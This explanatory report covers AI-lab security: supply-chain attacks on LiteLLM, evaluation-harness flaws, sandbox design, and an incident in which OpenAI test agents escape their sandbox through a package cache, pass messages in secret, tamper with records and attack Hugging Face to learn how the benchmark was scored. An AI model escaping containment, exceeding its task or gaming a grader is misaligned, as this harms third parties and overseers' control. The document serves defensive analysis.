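An attack on the gateway library LiteLLM affected AI companies through a supplier. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched infected machines for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM believed the attackers got its publishing credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in its build system.

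The LiteLLM incident was a malicious release, not a vulnerability. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its source repository, so reading the public code would not have revealed the attack. The release still has an entry in Python's advisory database (Schaumann, 2026, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*), so a simple count of advisories would include it among ordinary coding mistakes. LiteLLM told affected users to switch to a clean version and replace every secret on the machine.

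According to the security company SOCRadar (2026), users could receive LiteLLM without choosing it, as a component of other tools including MLflow and the agent framework CrewAI. Anyone who requested the newest version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes could get a malicious one. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components.

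Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and published samples that seemed to include internal messages. When Nolan wrote, reports that the breach had exposed AI companies' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed.

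Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, and OpenAI continued its projects with the company but investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A lab with a well-protected network could still have lost valuable data through Mercor. RAND's 2024 report left out training data partly because labs often collect it from public sources or buy it, so they don't fully control it.

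The total number of victims is unknown. In August, the security company CloudSEK said that about 434,000 files captured by the attackers pointed to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes this as a measure of potential exposure, not a count of victims. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions were released, leaving about 125 that appeared later. Most of the exposure therefore seems to have come from the Trivy compromise, and LiteLLM was a late stage of a larger campaign.

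Researchers attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI among the organisations the group hit and reports that Australian police charged two men on August 26. Attackers also target AI companies' own packages. LiteLLM reports that a different wave of attacks in May included a malicious version of the Python package that developers use to connect to Mistral AI's models.

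### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its Docker images so users could confirm where they came from. On October 21, the rebuilt system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM (2026)). A valid signature shows that a release came from the project's release system, so it offers no protection when an attacker controls that system.

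Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. Although the tool had a modest role, the token gave access to everything the company published.

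The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Fewer companies than that were affected, because automated systems can download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon accounts could use. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

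### Whether labs differ from other cloud companies

An AI lab arguably has much the same security problem as any other company that runs software in the cloud. Only five of the 38 attack routes in RAND's 2024 report are specific to AI, and two of those five, flaws in machine-learning software and attacks on its supply chain, have close equivalents elsewhere. The intruders in these cases used stolen keys and insecure suppliers. Other companies also hold secrets that they can't recover after a leak, such as medical records. A lab that treats its situation as unique might spend heavily on specialised defences but fail to revoke an old key.

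The opposing view is based on what the intruder gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the data centres that train leading models "a distinct class of infrastructure", because they hold weights, algorithms and training data in one place. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that states such as China and Russia may want to sabotage, as well as steal, AI systems used by armed forces or critical infrastructure. An analysis by Lava Labs, described by SecurityWeek, also points to a technical difference, warning that a shortage of GPUs leads some new AI data centres to use processors that isolate users less well.

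The strongest reason to treat labs differently may be that outsiders could bear much of the harm from a breach. An ordinary company can decide how much risk to accept when the losses are mainly its own. If a stolen model helped criminals attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on others, so the lab's commercial interests alone would lead it to spend too little on security. This argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and it weakens once anyone can download a comparable model. GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits within months, so a stolen model's advantage may not last long, though a planted fault in a widely used model could do harm for longer.

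The two views differ more in their priorities than in their facts. Ordinary measures such as quick patching, narrow permissions and cancelling exposed keys would have prevented or limited several of the attacks described here, and a lab needs them before anything else. A lab whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service also needs controls that most cloud companies can do without, such as a hardware limit on copying weights and a trustworthy record of each change to a training run.

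### What labs do not disclose

The few publicly known intrusions at AI labs include those at ByteDance and Mercor and a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither ByteDance nor Mercor confirmed that anyone had stolen a leading model's weights.

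This short list is weak evidence that labs are secure. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often remain undetected for years, and a lab may not know that someone has copied a file. Labs also have good reasons to keep breaches quiet, since details could help other attackers or alarm customers. Their in-house code rarely appears in vulnerability records, so outsiders can't use those records to judge its security.

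The public record also does not show how often a flaw in a notebook server or an agent framework has led to the theft of model weights. Researchers can demonstrate such a flaw and observe criminals exploiting it on decoy systems, but the later steps of a theft depend on a lab's permissions and internal network, which the lab keeps private. A lab could let independent auditors test those steps and publish the results without revealing the details.

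## How flaws can distort evaluation results

Labs test their models on the same kinds of software they use for other work, so a flaw in that software can change what a lab believes about a model, even if nobody steals anything. Test scores influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. Both outsiders and the model being tested can trigger some of these flaws.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

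Suppose a test asks an agent to repair a bug in a small program. An evaluation harness runs the test, such as *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its release notes, in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), list fixes to most of the steps below.

The harness first starts a container from a task image, a packaged copy of the program and the tools the agent needs. An outsider who can replace the image, or a package inside it, could make the task easier or impossible. The benchmark's author might also accidentally leave the correct solution in the image, where the agent could find it.

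The agent's commands run in a sandbox. Inspect's "local" sandbox shares a file system with the evaluation itself, and UK AISI advises using it only inside another sandbox, while the Docker version uses a container. An agent that can reach files outside its sandbox may be able to read the answers or alter the grader. Inspect version 0.3.280, released on October 14, 2026, stopped giving Docker sandboxes writable folders on the host machine by default. The next day's release fixed a function that unpacked agent-controlled archives on the host. A sandbox can also be too restrictive, and a capable agent may fail because a program it needs is missing.

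The harness also connects the agent to the model. An outsider who controlled a gateway between them could alter the model's replies or replace them with another model's. A lost reply might also be scored as a wrong answer. Some agents run inside the sandbox and reach the model through a bridge in Inspect. Before version 0.3.255, released on August 9, such an agent could use the bridge to get web access that the test did not allow. The agent could also make Inspect fetch a web address or read a file on the host. This flaw was similar to LMDeploy's server-side request forgery.

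When the agent stops, a grader checks its work, perhaps by running tests on the repaired program. Inspect's mathematics grader had the same flaw as the calculator that used eval. A model's answer could run Python code on the evaluator's machine, where it might have changed the score. Version 0.3.256, released on August 11, fixed this with a parser that reads mathematical expressions without executing them.

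Inspect records the model's replies, commands and results in a log. Version 0.3.286, released on October 28, closed a gap that let an agent's commands bypass this recording. It also stopped Inspect from loading code files named in a log when someone recalculates the scores. Before this fix, recalculating scores from a stranger's log carried some of the risk of opening a pickle file, which can run code when loaded.

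Finally, the harness turns the grades into a score, and mistakes in this step can distort results even without an attacker. Until version 0.3.277, released on October 6, two of Inspect's scoring functions gave full marks if cleaning up the text left the correct answer empty. An update in September fixed the opposite mistake, in which a correct multiple-choice answer counted as wrong if the model had put the letter in bold.

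The release notes give no CVE identifiers for these fixes and do not say whether the flaws changed any published score.

### Scores that are too high, too low or impossible to confirm

An agent's score is too high if the agent exploited access to the answers or the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that many run the agent and the grader in the same file system or process, with no trust boundary between them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents found answers online or altered the scoring code.

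An agent's score is too low if a faulty environment prevents it from completing a task it could otherwise do, or if the grader rejects a correct solution. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a score of 0% over many attempts as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. In a test of dangerous abilities, an underestimate can be worse than an overestimate, because a missing tool may make a dangerous model look harmless.

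A correct score can also be impossible to confirm if someone could have altered the logs or task images. In the July 2026 incident, agents replaced a cached test image, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test had run the replacement. OpenAI's models had also tried to tamper with their own records. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but it may have missed others.

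### Leaked answers and broken tasks in ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of them in its tests. The other 700 are a combined total over many attempts, not any one model's score.

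A model that solves 700 of a test's 898 tasks scores 78.0%. If it also gets 50 of the remaining tasks right by using leaked answers, its score rises to 83.5%. The usual 95% margin of error for a test of this size is about 2.7 points either way, so the leak would raise the score by about twice that margin. The margin covers only chance, and running more tasks would not reveal the leak.

Broken tasks could have a larger effect. OpenAI says the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If 99 of the 198 unsolved tasks were impossible and the evaluator removed them, the same 700 solutions would give a score of 87.6% (700 ÷ 799). An evaluator can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one by the failure count alone. If a model solves several tasks that no earlier model could, it may be more capable or it may have found the answers. Somebody has to read the logs to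 find out which.

### Audits of published results

Ordinary bugs can also change which agent scores higher. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated parts of two public leaderboards from their published files. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose tests include airline customer service. On the 41 airline tasks that involve the booking database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent designed for the benchmark.

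The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished in a way that didn't count as an ending. HAL had graded only 51% of the general-purpose agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and had stored the rest as failures. Liu graded the ungraded conversations from the saved records, without running either agent again. The general-purpose agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap between the two agents.

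Most of that gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. On these tasks, the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, so some of the new passes may not reflect much skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. The correction shows that HAL's comparison was unfair, but it is weaker evidence that the general-purpose agent is good at the job.

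HAL also recorded the grader's actions as the agent's, because the grader checked results by carrying out the correct actions itself and the software added them to the same list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appeared even though the agent had used no tools. Anyone who used these records to study or train agents would have included the grader's actions along with the agent's.

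HAL's maintainers confirmed the findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but they had not changed the original scores and records by early November. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit can't show how common such errors are. Liu also corrected an earlier version of the audit, which had missed 73 conversations that HAL had graded.

Other audits look for the same problems in more benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to see whether the agent, the grader or a broken task was at fault. Because it includes only failures, it can find scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts defects by the part of the benchmark they affect, such as the reference answers, evaluation scripts or environment. It argues that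 benchmarks should be checked more than once, since problems have turned up even in ones that people had already verified.

### When a result can be rescued

A flaw in a harness does not necessarily invalidate its scores. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three findings. "Exposure" means that a shortcut existed, "engagement" means that the agent used it, and "mislead" means that the resulting score overstates the ability the test was meant to measure. Finding that an agent could reach the answers establishes only exposure, so the evaluator still has to read the logs to see whether it did.

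In the ExploitGym example, a reviewer with complete logs could identify the 50 tasks with leaked answers. Counting them as failures would bring the score back to 78.0%, but this assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without the leaked answers. Excluding them would give 700 ÷ 848 = 82.5%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Rerunning the 50 tasks with the answers inaccessible would be more reliable than either assumption, unless the model had since been trained on the leaked answers.

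ExploitGym's scoring includes a review of this kind, in which a second AI agent reads the record of each apparent success and judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw. Logs can serve the same purpose in other tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses them to check that Inspect's version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, worked as intended.

If the grader failed, an evaluator may be able to grade the saved work again, as Liu did, but the new grades also need checking. On τ²-bench, the other leaderboard in Liu's audit, newer grading software misread four older files and rebuilt the test without some of its tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software still reported them as results. Even a correct, announced fix to τ²-bench moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If the environment failed and the agent never had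 a fair attempt, the evaluator has to run the task again because there is no finished work to grade.

Rerunning an evaluation can be fairly cheap. One HAL run of the 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $74.99, although the leaderboard listed $149.98 because the software had counted some model calls twice. But a rerun may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model, and it won't exactly reproduce the original result because the model's answers vary randomly.

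Logs are of little use if an intruder or the agent could have changed them. The evaluator needs a separate record that neither could write to, such as the model provider's record of requests. To check whether a task image has changed, the evaluator can compare its digest, a short code computed from the image's contents, with one stored safely before the test. If no trustworthy record exists, the safest course is to rebuild the images from clean sources and run the test again.

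Scores from before and after a fix may not be comparable either. Inspect had 14 releases in October 2026. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the framework, gives each test a version number. Its *Task Versioning* requires authors to raise the number after any fix that could change results. Liu recommends that leaderboards also state which version of the grading software produced each score and what share of attempts it graded. If the general-purpose airline agent's score had been reported as "30%, with 51% graded", readers would have known that something was wrong.

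HAL's warnings are on its website, so people who downloaded the records earlier may never see them. Liu suggests adding a machine-readable list of known errors to the dataset itself.

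## Sandboxes and the containment of agents

A lab that tests how well its agents can hack needs a sandbox that holds even when the agents attack it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sandbox through a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected to it, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A sandbox's security therefore depends on what it is connected to as well as on its type.

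### What a sandbox shares with its host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and network connections. Programs request these resources through system calls. The main types of sandbox differ in which software handles those calls.

A container is an ordinary process on the host machine. The kernel gives it a separate view of files, processes and network connections, and limits its use of memory and processor time. Containers start quickly and use few resources, which makes them popular for evaluations and coding agents. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it can take over the host and every other container on it.

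A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, runs between the agent and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. To escape, an agent would usually need to exploit one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. The extra layer slows down programs that open many files or connections, and some programs don't work in it.

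A small virtual machine, such as one created with Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. An agent that takes over this kernel still controls only the virtual machine. The virtual machine and the host share the processor, the software that manages virtual machines, and a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Flaws in these parts exist but are rarer than kernel flaws. A virtual machine also needs more memory than a container and is harder to connect to a GPU.

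### Flaws in the outer layers

Software that sets up or surrounds a sandbox can also let an agent out. Containers cannot normally use a GPU, so many AI companies install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs setup code on the host with full privileges whenever a GPU container starts. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that a setting in a container's image could influence which code this step loaded (CVE-2025-23266, severity score 9.0). A malicious image could therefore take over the host and access the data of any other customers on the same machine. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it.

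Docker and Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, usually start containers with a program called runc. In CVE-2024-21626, runc left a folder on the host open while it started a container, and the container could use it to reach the host's files. Version 1.1.12 fixed the flaw in January 2024. With both flaws, the kernel correctly separated the running container from the host, but the software that started the container had left a way around that separation.

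A network filter limits which outside addresses a sandbox can contact. On October 12, 2026, the security company AIR described a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, a popular service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate. While checking the certificate, the server would contact an address of the agent's choice and pass on data. The filter would not detect a violation because the sandbox would never connect to a forbidden address. AIR knew of no attacks. When Smalley's article appeared on October 13, Vercel was still looking for a fix and had told AIR that it was unclear how one would work.

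A stronger type of sandbox would not have prevented the Vercel leak, because the data left through a permitted connection. The approved server was in effect part of the sandbox's boundary. The same is true of any service an agent can reach from inside the sandbox, since the agent may be able to make the service do things the agent cannot do directly.

### The package cache in OpenAI's test environment

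OpenAI (2026) first described its test environment as "highly isolated". Agents worked in containers without direct internet access. To let them install software packages, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public sources and keeps copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines. This is a common arrangement and is safer than letting every container download from the internet.

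The cache itself needed internet access, however, and many test environments logged in to it with the same credential. That credential also let agents store files, and OpenAI found that agents used it to leave each other messages without exploiting any vulnerability. The cache therefore connected the sandboxes to each other as well as to the internet.

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through the cache instead.

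### The flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face

The agents used flaws in the cache to reach the internet, then combined login credentials they found there with flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to enter its production systems. The flaws were of familiar types:

| Software | Type of flaw | Identifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | Server-side request forgery | Several possible matches | July 2026 releases |
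| Artifactory | Accepted a forged login token | CVE-2026-65616 (probable) | 7.146.27 |
| Artifactory | Deserialization of package data | CVE-2026-65617 (probable) | 7.146.34 and 7.161.15 |
| Artifactory | Writing outside the intended cache folder | CVE-2026-66384 | 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Reading local files named in a data file | None known | Closed by July 16 |
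| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Template injection | None known | Closed by July 16 |

OpenAI names only CVE-2026-66384, the flaw that let agents replace a cached test image. The two probable matches come from comparing OpenAI's descriptions with JFrog's advisories. JFrog also lists fixes for older versions.

The first Hugging Face flaw involved HDF5 files, which can reference data stored in other files. Hugging Face's software followed such references to files on its own machine and returned their contents, including passwords and keys. The second flaw resembled the calculator's use of eval. The software evaluated templates in a dataset's settings without a sandbox, so a template could run commands.

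Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called both of these routes code execution. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), corrects this and describes the first route as a way to read files. OpenAI's account matches the later timeline.

JFrog's list of advisories grew quickly after the incident. It contains 20 Artifactory flaws published between December 2021 and January 2026, and another 43 published between July 27 and August 28, 2026. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Artifactory was probably no less secure in 2026 than before, but people and models were examining it much more closely. Companies that used it as a barrier had been relying on software with dozens of undiscovered flaws.

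### The systems affected

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents altered one of its private code repositories and proposed a change, but nobody merged or released it.

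OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, using login details that were already public. They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and launched much of the attack from there. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. Within OpenAI, they compromised the package cache and later a research cluster, but the company found no effect on its products or customer data.

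### The alerts before the breach

The first warnings came from training runs. According to OpenAI, an agent wrote a file to the cache on April 20, and another left a note on May 12 asking for a missing file. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the cache. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of the messages.

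On June 27 a monitoring tool detected something in the research environment scanning for open network ports. Responders traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. They also saw that the agents were using the cache to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the cache the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July 5.

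By then the agents' heavy use had made the cache crash. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user, along with added programs that could run commands. They took the cache offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 OpenAI brought up a rebuilt cache without the shared credential and with the known vulnerable functions blocked. It also reported the login-token flaw to JFrog that day. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

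The repair failed at 00:06 UTC on July 8, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt cache came online, when an agent reached an outside website. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names, which required no login.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises the speed of the response and reports that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If JFrog means the events of early July, the patches could only have covered the flaws known at the time, because agents later exploited others. Fast patches matter, as JFrog says, but they were not enough to contain agents that were still looking for new flaws.

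### From the breach to the disclosures

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday, July 11, and continued until Monday, July 13. OpenAI did not discover the attack through its own alerts during those three days. Hugging Face noticed it with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The company closed the two routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

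Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Using its own machines also kept stolen passwords in the logs from reaching another company.

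Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the cache's permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Over those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. They also escaped from a container through CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw that was already public and had an available exploit. If the container had been running inside a small virtual machine, the agents would have had another kernel to get past.

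On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The agents' origin was discovered nine days after their first command on a Hugging Face machine.

### Which earlier signal could have stopped it

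The sighting in late May was the earliest warning, more than six weeks before the breach. An investigation then might have revealed that the cache was a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI trained the internal model that led the July attack while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and later found that such behaviour had increased during training. Closing the cache in May would have removed some of the model's opportunities to learn this behaviour, and so might have changed the model.

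The June 27 alert was more specific, because the responders understood that agents were moving through the network. Stopping that run would have sacrificed little, but would probably not have prevented the July breach by itself, because agents in new runs would still have had access to a cache with undiscovered flaws.

July 5 was probably the best chance to close the route the agents used. The cache was already offline, and responders had evidence that OpenAI's own agents had taken control of it. The responders fixed the faults they knew about and reconnected it, much as SGLang's and Langflow's developers fixed individual flaws in software where more kept turning up. If OpenAI had kept the cache disconnected from hacking tests, as it did after July 20, the agents would have lost that route. Some tests would have been impossible, because agents also need packages for legitimate work.

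OpenAI also had monitors that scan models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 people saw an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue.

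Most of what is known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

### Security failure or model misbehaviour

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let all of them reach one component that had network access. Horatau points out that web browser developers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through the sandbox, so they build further defences behind it. OpenAI had more reason than most companies to assume the same, because it was running models trained to find and exploit flaws.

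This account explains how the agents got out, but not why so many tried. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get a solution. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part.

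OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four tendencies: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The evidence for persistence is strong. The benchmark's 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that most had already worked out how to produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had read about ExploitGym's review of how each answer was obtained and aimed to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test left out that review, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

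Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that some observers consider the incident the first real case of humans losing control of an AI system, and warns that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud service was a simulation. Most of its actions also failed. Agents can still do serious damage without destroying anything, by copying passwords and private code.

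Schneier, a security expert, asks why the United States is not charging OpenAI under its computer fraud law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. The comparison implies that the people who ran the experiment are responsible, regardless of why the models acted as they did.

The two explanations are compatible, and either better-behaved agents or better isolation might have prevented the breach. The agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face if they had stopped when the task seemed impossible, and a cache without a route to the internet would have blocked any attempt. OpenAI could not reasonably rely on good behaviour in this test, because it had told the models to attack software and had removed safeguards to measure how well they could do it. The isolation had to work without the models' cooperation, which makes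 the security explanation the stronger one here. The misbehaviour matters more for predicting what agents will do when nobody has asked them to hack anything.

### What carries over to deployed agents

OpenAI says its products have safeguards that were missing from this test. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, and system prompts instruct the model to stay within its task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can also review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the normal product instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

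These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests of a known incident. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If it applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so, and a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board. Some of the protections are part of OpenAI's products, not the model, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model would need to add its own instructions and review of risky actions.

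The trouble in May began when agents hit obstacles in ordinary tasks, not in a hacking test. One agent had a spreadsheet task with links it could not open, and another needed a protein database that was missing. A deployed agent can easily face a dead link or a lost file, and it may try to work around the problem when it should report it.

Deployed agents may also reach other systems with far less effort. OpenAI's test agents had to find new flaws before they could use the internet, while a coding agent on a developer's computer often has internet access and the developer's keys from the start. If its owner puts it in a sandbox, the owner has to scrutinize the package cache, approved websites and tool connectors it can reach as closely as the sandbox itself. The owner has to find out what each service can do for the agent, which credentials the service holds, and whether agents can exchange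 data through it.

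## Defences and their costs

A company that runs AI software can try to remove the software's flaws, keep outsiders from reaching them, limit what an intruder can do, or shorten the time an intruder has. Different people bear the costs of these defences, which may be one reason some spread slowly.

| What the defence removes | Examples | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Data-only formats, memory-safe parsers | Maintainers, who have to rewrite code |
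| The exposure | Logins by default, closed ports | Users, who have to manage keys and connections |
| The reach | Separate credentials, blocked outbound traffic, small virtual machines | Researchers, who lose shared services and internet access |
| The delay | Inventories, fast patching, alerts that can stop a run | Operators, who need staff on call |

### Removing the flaw

A data-only format such as safetensors removes a class of flaws because files in this format cannot call functions. It also protects users who never read security notices. The ShadowMQ fixes that replaced pickle had the same advantage.

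Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, remove another class of vulnerability by keeping a program from reading or writing outside its own data. The July attack on Hugging Face exploited a flaw of this type. According to OpenAI, an agent used an HDF5 file to make a production machine read past the end of a block of data and return part of the neighbouring memory. A parser written in a memory-safe language would probably have prevented that. It would not have stopped the other HDF5 attack, which used the format's support for references to other files. Software that opens files from strangers has to refuse such references.

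Rewriting a mature parser takes a lot of work and can introduce new bugs, and users still expect the new version to open their old files. Maintainers can reduce the work by starting with the code that reads outside input.

### Removing the exposure

Logins and closed ports can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, as long as no function skips the login check. Some functions in OpenAI's package cache did not require a login. On July 9, agents used one of them to get access tokens that were valid for a year. Ten days later, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key in a part of the cache that was readable without a login, and used it to create a new administrator login.

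Adding logins to internal services takes fairly little work, but someone has to issue a key to each program and replace it when it expires. Closing a port is simpler, but staff who work remotely then need another way in.

### Limiting the reach

If each test environment has its own credential, responders can cancel one without stopping the rest, and they can tell from the logs which environment used it. OpenAI had neither advantage because many of its test environments shared one credential. Credentials that expire quickly also limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't help if the thief has the key used to sign new ones.

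A sandbox without outbound traffic must have its software installed in advance. If a test uses ten known packages, the evaluator can build them into the task image, so the agent needs no package cache. Someone has to rebuild the image whenever the list changes, and this doesn't work well for tests where the agent must choose its own packages.

### Controls that fail together

If a sandbox and a network filter each fail to stop 1% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of attacks (1% × 1%).

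If two controls each fail in 1% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of attacks. If they rely on a shared service that causes nine-tenths of each control's failures, both fail in about 0.9% of attacks, 90 times as often. Even if the service causes only a tenth of each control's failures, both fail in about 0.11% of attacks (0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%), 11 times the rate for independent controls.

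In July, OpenAI's sandboxes and its network filter both made an exception for the package cache, so flaws in the cache defeated both. A third control with the same exception would have added very little protection. RAND's higher security levels require up to eight layers of defence, but extra layers help little if they share a weak point, such as one administrator's account.

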